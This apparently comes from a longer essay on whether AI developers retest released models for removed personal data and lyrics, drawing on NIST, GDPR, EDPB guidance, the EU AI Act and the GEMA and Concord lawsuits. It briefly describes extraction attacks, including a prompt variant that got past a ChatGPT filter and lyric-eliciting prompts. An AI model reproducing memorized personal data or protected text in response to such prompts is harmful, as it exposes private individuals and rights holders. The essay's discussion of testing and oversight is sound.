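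*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes similar incentives. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. The report also cites legal exposure and trade secrets as reasons for withholding information about training data and models.

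Some secrecy is reasonable, because it protects the people on the list of removed items and keeps the test questions out of training. Google withholds the questions in some of its Gemini safety evaluations from the team that develops the models. A developer could do the same with an extraction test and still publish the date it last ran the test.

OpenAI's internal project Giraffe may be an example of unpublished monitoring, though its purpose is disputed in the news publishers' lawsuit. Public information about it comes mostly from court filings, so a survey of OpenAI's release reports could easily have missed it.

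Reuel and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation, that developers publish little about privacy because they lack reliable ways to measure it. This is partly convincing. As Hayes and colleagues point out, extraction is hard to measure because researchers keep finding better ways to do it. But Google has published nearly the same test for several models, so a lack of methods doesn't explain why other developers publish nothing.

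### Obstacles to repeated testing

Participants in the NIST workshops complained that there are no agreed standards for monitoring AI systems after release. One said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants also worried about invading users' privacy, the cost of thorough monitoring, and the difficulty of hiring people who can do it. One said that customers have to want monitoring, because otherwise they have no reason to pay for it.

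Some of these problems are smaller for removed content. A developer that has kept a list of what it removed already knows what to look for. An extraction test uses the developer's own questions, so nobody has to read users' conversations. The privacy concern is much stronger for searches of live outputs or old logs, which do involve those conversations.

A large developer can't easily justify skipping these checks because of their cost. Testing for 1,000 people's phone numbers, with 3,000 answers collected for each, would take three million answers per model version. That is a lot for a small research group but little for a company whose chatbot answers hundreds of millions of people. A small company that adapts somebody else's model might reasonably test fewer items or take fewer samples, but it could then rule out only higher leak rates.

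Lack of demand may be a bigger problem. Most customers would never notice that the plumber's number had returned, so they are unlikely to pay for a test for it. The plumber cares a great deal, but she may not be a customer. Unless a law or contract requires the test, a product team could easily put it off to work on something customers have requested.

It can also be unclear who should run the checks. Workshop participants asked who should monitor a system and who should fix the problems that monitoring finds. In the plumber's case, the privacy team might hold the complaint, the research team might have carried out the unlearning, and a product team might decide when to release a new version. If no team is assigned to rerun the extraction test, each could assume another has done it.

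### How often is often enough?

Rao and colleagues list the right frequency for monitoring as an open question. Workshop participants asked whether events or the passage of time should trigger a test. One paper the report cites also raises the question of when a developer can stop evaluating a model, and whether it should stop when a more powerful one comes out.

Developers can partly settle how often to test for removed content by repeating the test after any change that could bring the content back, and also on a schedule if the model can search the web. With monthly checks, a republished page would go undetected for about 15 days on average, assuming it is equally likely to appear at any time and the check always catches it. Releasing a newer model is not a good reason to stop testing an older one that people still use.

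Google already repeats some tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. In *Gemini 2.5*, the company says it runs them at "a regular cadence" and whenever it expects or sees exceptional progress. It sets warning levels well below the point at which a model would become dangerous, so that a model below the warning level is unlikely to become dangerous before the next test. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a warning level for cyberattacks, Google planned to test for that ability more often.

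Google's approach shows that a developer can commit to regular testing when it considers a risk serious enough. But the approach would work less well for removed content, because Google assumes that dangerous abilities grow fairly steadily between tests, whereas one fine-tuning run or a change of precision can bring removed text back all at once. The developer could get some warning by tracking the probability of the plumber's number in each version, but it would still have to test every update.

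Updates can arrive quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of documents that describe the company's models, gives these dates for four versions of Gemini Flash in 2026:

| Version | Model card published or updated | Days since the previous card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19 | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | 20 |

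Some of these dates may be later than the releases, because the index gives the date of the latest update. Still, a developer on this schedule would need at least four rounds of testing in less than four months. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes the model as based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, so any memorized content in the older version could have carried over. The document states Google may update model cards "from time to time" with new evaluations, but gives no fixed interval.

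Developers can also publish detailed results well after people start using a model. Google's early model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, lists versions from March 25 and May 6, 2025. Fortune reported that Google planned to publish a fuller technical report once the final version was widely available. The report containing the memorization results appeared in July. Google may have run the tests much earlier, but outsiders could not see the results while using those first versions.

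### What the known cases suggest

The leaks that outsiders found give a few clues about whether developers repeat their tests. Dropbox's variant of the ChatGPT attack got past OpenAI's first filter, perhaps because OpenAI hadn't tested similar prompts, or because it had tested some but missed the one Dropbox found.

The study of extracted books is slightly more informative, because the procedure still worked on some of the systems 90 days after the researchers had notified the companies. The companies responsible for those systems could have discovered this by rerunning it. They may have done so and decided that a fix was too difficult or not urgent, so even this case doesn't show that they failed to test.

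These cases suggest that repeated testing, if it happened, did not reliably lead to a lasting fix. We can't use them to estimate how often developers test for removed content, because a developer might run hundreds of successful checks without anyone outside the company hearing about them.

Google probably tests at least some new models for memorization, since it has published the results. Other large developers may also run similar tests privately, given the legal risks. It is much less certain whether any of them goes back to a released model and checks for a particular person's phone number. The plumber would have to ask the company when it last ran the test and on which version, and she would have no easy way to verify the answer.

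## What do laws, courts and standards require after release?

The plumber can't check whether a developer has rerun its test, but a regulator or a court may be able to make the developer answer. Most applicable rules require a result, such as erasing her number or not reproducing a song. A few also call for repeated checks, but none of the main rules sets a standard test for removed content.

### The right to erasure

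The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data deleted in certain cases, for example when an organisation had no lawful basis for using it. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must delete it without undue delay. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

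The GDPR makes controllers responsible for showing that they comply with its principles, so a developer that claims to have erased the plumber's number should have some evidence, even though Article 17 doesn't mention tests. If the number returns after an update, the developer is arguably using data it should have erased. On that reading, the duty continues for as long as the model is in use, though the GDPR sets no schedule for checking.

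Controllers must also tell everyone they gave the data to that it has been erased, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This duty could matter to companies that built products on an earlier version of the model. But Grasshoff and colleagues note that companies in these supply chains usually know only their immediate suppliers and customers.

Lawyers and regulators disagree about how much a developer must do when a person asks for their data to be erased. The French regulator, the CNIL, concludes that a developer "may in principle" reject such a request because retraining is very expensive. Grasshoff and colleagues contrast this with a legal analysis by Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that people can demand full retraining because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. That premise is too strong, because developers can also provide a guarantee through cheaper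 procedures built in before training.

A developer could also refuse by citing the CNIL's view that finding a particular person within a model is not generally possible. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this view would let developers refuse most requests. The plumber is in a better position than many people because the GDPR lets her supply extra information to identify herself, such as a screenshot containing her name and number, so the developer would know exactly what to look for.

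### When does a model contain personal data?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and must judge each case separately. The opinion addresses an argument a developer might make, that the weights are only statistics and so there is nothing to erase from them.

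The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting training data about a person directly from the model, or obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, is "insignificant". This likelihood is judged by the means that someone could reasonably be expected to use. The standard applies to every person in the data, so a low average leak rate is not enough if the model reliably outputs one person's phone number.

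The EDPB tells regulators to consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the developer's tests. Its examples include testing whether the model repeats training text, whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and whether an attacker can reconstruct that data. It adds that passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covers. Regulators must also take new technology into account, so a model that seemed anonymous in 2024 might no longer count as anonymous after researchers find a better way to extract data.

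This is a good reason to repeat the tests, but the EDPB gives no interval, number of samples or pass mark. It expects more thorough testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. It also notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may not prevent direct extraction.

If the developer's records don't support its claim of anonymity, a regulator can conclude that the developer has failed to account for its use of personal data. If the model was trained unlawfully, the regulator can order the developer to delete part of the training data or, in serious cases, the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, and the regulator can consider whether retraining would solve the problem. The opinion guides regulators in applying the GDPR and creates no new law.

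The EDPB's training material goes a little further. Its chapter for engineers and security staff, *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, recommends audits at release and periodically afterwards, including checks for memorized personal information, but sets no interval. According to the chapter, the EDPB also expects developers to consider ways to remove or suppress personal data in trained models. The opinion is more cautious and lists them among measures that go beyond what the law requires.

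A 2024 amendment to California's consumer privacy law, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. When someone asks a larger business covered by the law to delete their personal information, the business must consider its models too, and it normally has 45 days to respond. The amendment doesn't require the business to test a model before or after deletion.

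California's right to deletion may still not help the plumber. It covers information that a business collected from the person making the request, and it excludes much publicly available information. A number that the developer copied from a public trade directory could fall outside the law on both grounds. The law would be more useful to a customer who typed her own number into a chatbot whose developer then trained on the conversation.

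### AI rules and voluntary guidance

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, keep the documentation up to date, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

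None of these duties specifically concerns removed content. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer. Developers who sign its copyright chapter promise to use proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. They also promise to give copyright holders a contact point and to deal with well-supported complaints within a reasonable time. The chapter sets no schedule for retesting the safeguards.

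OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's entire code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code's copyright commitments therefore don't cover xAI, whose Grok 3 was one of the models that recited most of a Harry Potter novel.

Only the safety chapter sets a regular interval. Developers agree to monitor their most powerful models after release and, with some exceptions, to update their risk reports on the most capable ones at least every six months. The chapter focuses on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the return of dangerous knowledge about viruses that a developer had removed would be relevant to such a report, though a leaked phone number almost certainly would not be.

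In the United States, NIST published its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024. It suggests periodically monitoring a model's outputs for privacy risks and red teaming the model to see whether it reveals training data or personal information. This is closer to a repeated extraction test than anything in Article 17, but the profile is voluntary and sets no interval. NIST's later report on monitoring deployed systems listed how often to monitor as an open question.

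### The Munich injunction

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich ordered the companies to stop reproducing the lyrics, both in their models and in the chatbot's answers (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). Each breach of the order can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

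A filter could satisfy the part of the Munich court's order about answers, but only a licence or a model without the lyrics would satisfy the part about lyrics stored in the model. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests combining filters and internal guidelines with licences or retraining.

GEMA's lawyers had tested for extraction by simply asking the chatbot for the words of each song, then for the chorus or a verse, with web search switched off. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics were in its training data but argued that the lawyers had provoked the answers, partly by using custom chatbots described as experts on lyrics. To show how a user could steer the output, it presented a 13-question puzzle whose answers combined into lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the puzzle was very different from asking for a song by name.

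A user who provokes an output might be responsible for it, so a developer's test should include the plain questions that ordinary users would ask.

The judges also counted much shorter passages than many researchers do. For one song, four lines with a total of 15 words were enough, even though the chatbot had made up other parts of the lyrics. The 50-token rule from the ChatGPT study would probably have missed those lines, while Microsoft's 11-word limit for lyrics should catch them.

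In the court's view, a model can contain an unlawful copy even if extracting it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the weights. The developer could therefore pass an extraction test, with no lyrics in thousands of answers, and still be in breach.

Fines for ten separate breaches could total as much as €2.5 million, though judges set the amount and can treat closely connected acts as one breach. German courts impose such fines only on a defendant that is at fault, so dated records of careful testing could help a developer's defence. The order covers partial and altered versions of the lyrics, and the court expected OpenAI to work out which other outputs fall under it. OpenAI could therefore be fined if a later model recited the lyrics, without a new lawsuit about whether copying lyrics is lawful.

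OpenAI must also pay damages and report the extent of the copying since it launched the chatbot, along with the revenue. A developer that doesn't count matches in its live outputs would struggle to produce such a report. The judges held that OpenAI had known about memorization since at least 2021, when researchers published an extraction study with the help of an OpenAI employee. They also cited the later ChatGPT study.

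OpenAI asked for at least six months to comply. The court refused because GEMA had sent a formal warning more than a year earlier and OpenAI had said that training a new model takes six months.

The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an entry in a law firm's case tracker, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce each part of the ban if it deposits €200,000 as security. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision covers only the nine lyrics and that the judges did not refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which already had a related Hungarian case before it.

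In July 2026, LG München I (2026) issued a similar order against Suno, an AI music company, with the same maximum fine. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, reports that the judges again held that the model itself contained copies, contradicting a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. Both German decisions come from the same court, so the second is weak evidence of what higher courts will decide.

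### The agreement over Anthropic's lyrics safeguards

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in 2023. In January 2025, a judge in California approved an agreement that requires Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply similar ones to new models. If the publishers report that the safeguards are failing, Anthropic must investigate promptly and explain what it will do.

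The agreement between the publishers and Anthropic covers later versions, but it doesn't require regular tests, so the publishers have to find the failures. It is about suppressing lyrics and doesn't require Anthropic to remove them from the weights.

The agreement resolved part of the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It was not a final ruling on whether Anthropic had broken the law. Anthropic's promises will probably end with the case unless a judgment or settlement extends them. The Munich order lets OpenAI decide how to prevent copying and penalises it if it fails. This agreement instead gives Anthropic a procedure to follow when someone finds a failure.

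### A duty without an agreed test

| Rule | Who must act | Repeated checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 17 | Controllers of personal data | Not specified | In force since 2018 |
| EDPB opinion | Regulators, when assessing developers | Frequency counts, but no interval | Guidance from December 2024 |
| California privacy law | Larger businesses | Not specified | AI wording in force since January 2025 |
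| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | None specifically for removed content | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, copyright | Developers that sign | No schedule | Voluntary |
| Code of Practice, safety | Signatories with the most powerful models | Risk reports, usually at least every six months | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Any organisation that adopts it | Periodic, with no interval | Voluntary |
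| GEMA v. OpenAI | OpenAI | None, but each breach can bring a fine | Under appeal |
| Concord v. Anthropic | Anthropic | An investigation after a report | Temporary agreement from January 2025 |

Regulators have good reasons to leave the details open. A fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date, and developers might train their models to pass it. A public chatbot also needs different tests from a model used inside one hospital. Regulators can also argue that developers chose to train on personal or copyrighted material, so the people affected should not suffer because of technical difficulties.

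Developers reply that the law may require something they can't do. OpenAI told the Munich court that nobody can fully prevent a trained model from reproducing its training data, and that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn specific content. The experiments in which removed text returned after fine-tuning or quantization partly support this objection. It is a weaker reason to keep using the same model because, as the judges pointed out, a developer can train a new one without the material.

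OpenAI also argued that a ban over nine song lyrics could force it to withdraw its service from Germany, which would seriously harm users. The court answered that OpenAI could buy a licence and that other companies offered similar technology. A developer can license lyrics, but it can't buy a licence for the plumber's phone number. The cost of retraining is therefore a more serious objection for personal data, and the EDPB tells regulators to consider technical and financial feasibility when choosing a remedy.

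The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" risk, so two developers could both claim to meet its standard after doing different amounts of testing. If a regulator took the word to mean less than one leak in 1,000 answers, then by the 3/n rule a developer would need about 3,000 clean answers for each person, compared with about three million if the limit were one in a million.

Infeasibility is therefore a strong objection to making developers prove that nothing remains in the weights, but a much weaker one to making them rerun a fixed extraction test. A regulator could require such a test after every change that might bring the content back, and ask for dated records of the results. The regulator would have to let the developer keep enough of the deleted data to recognise a leak.

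If the plumber lives in the EU, she can already complain to her national data protection authority, which can demand test records that the company won't show her. The authority would then have to decide for itself whether 3,000 clean answers from last spring were enough.
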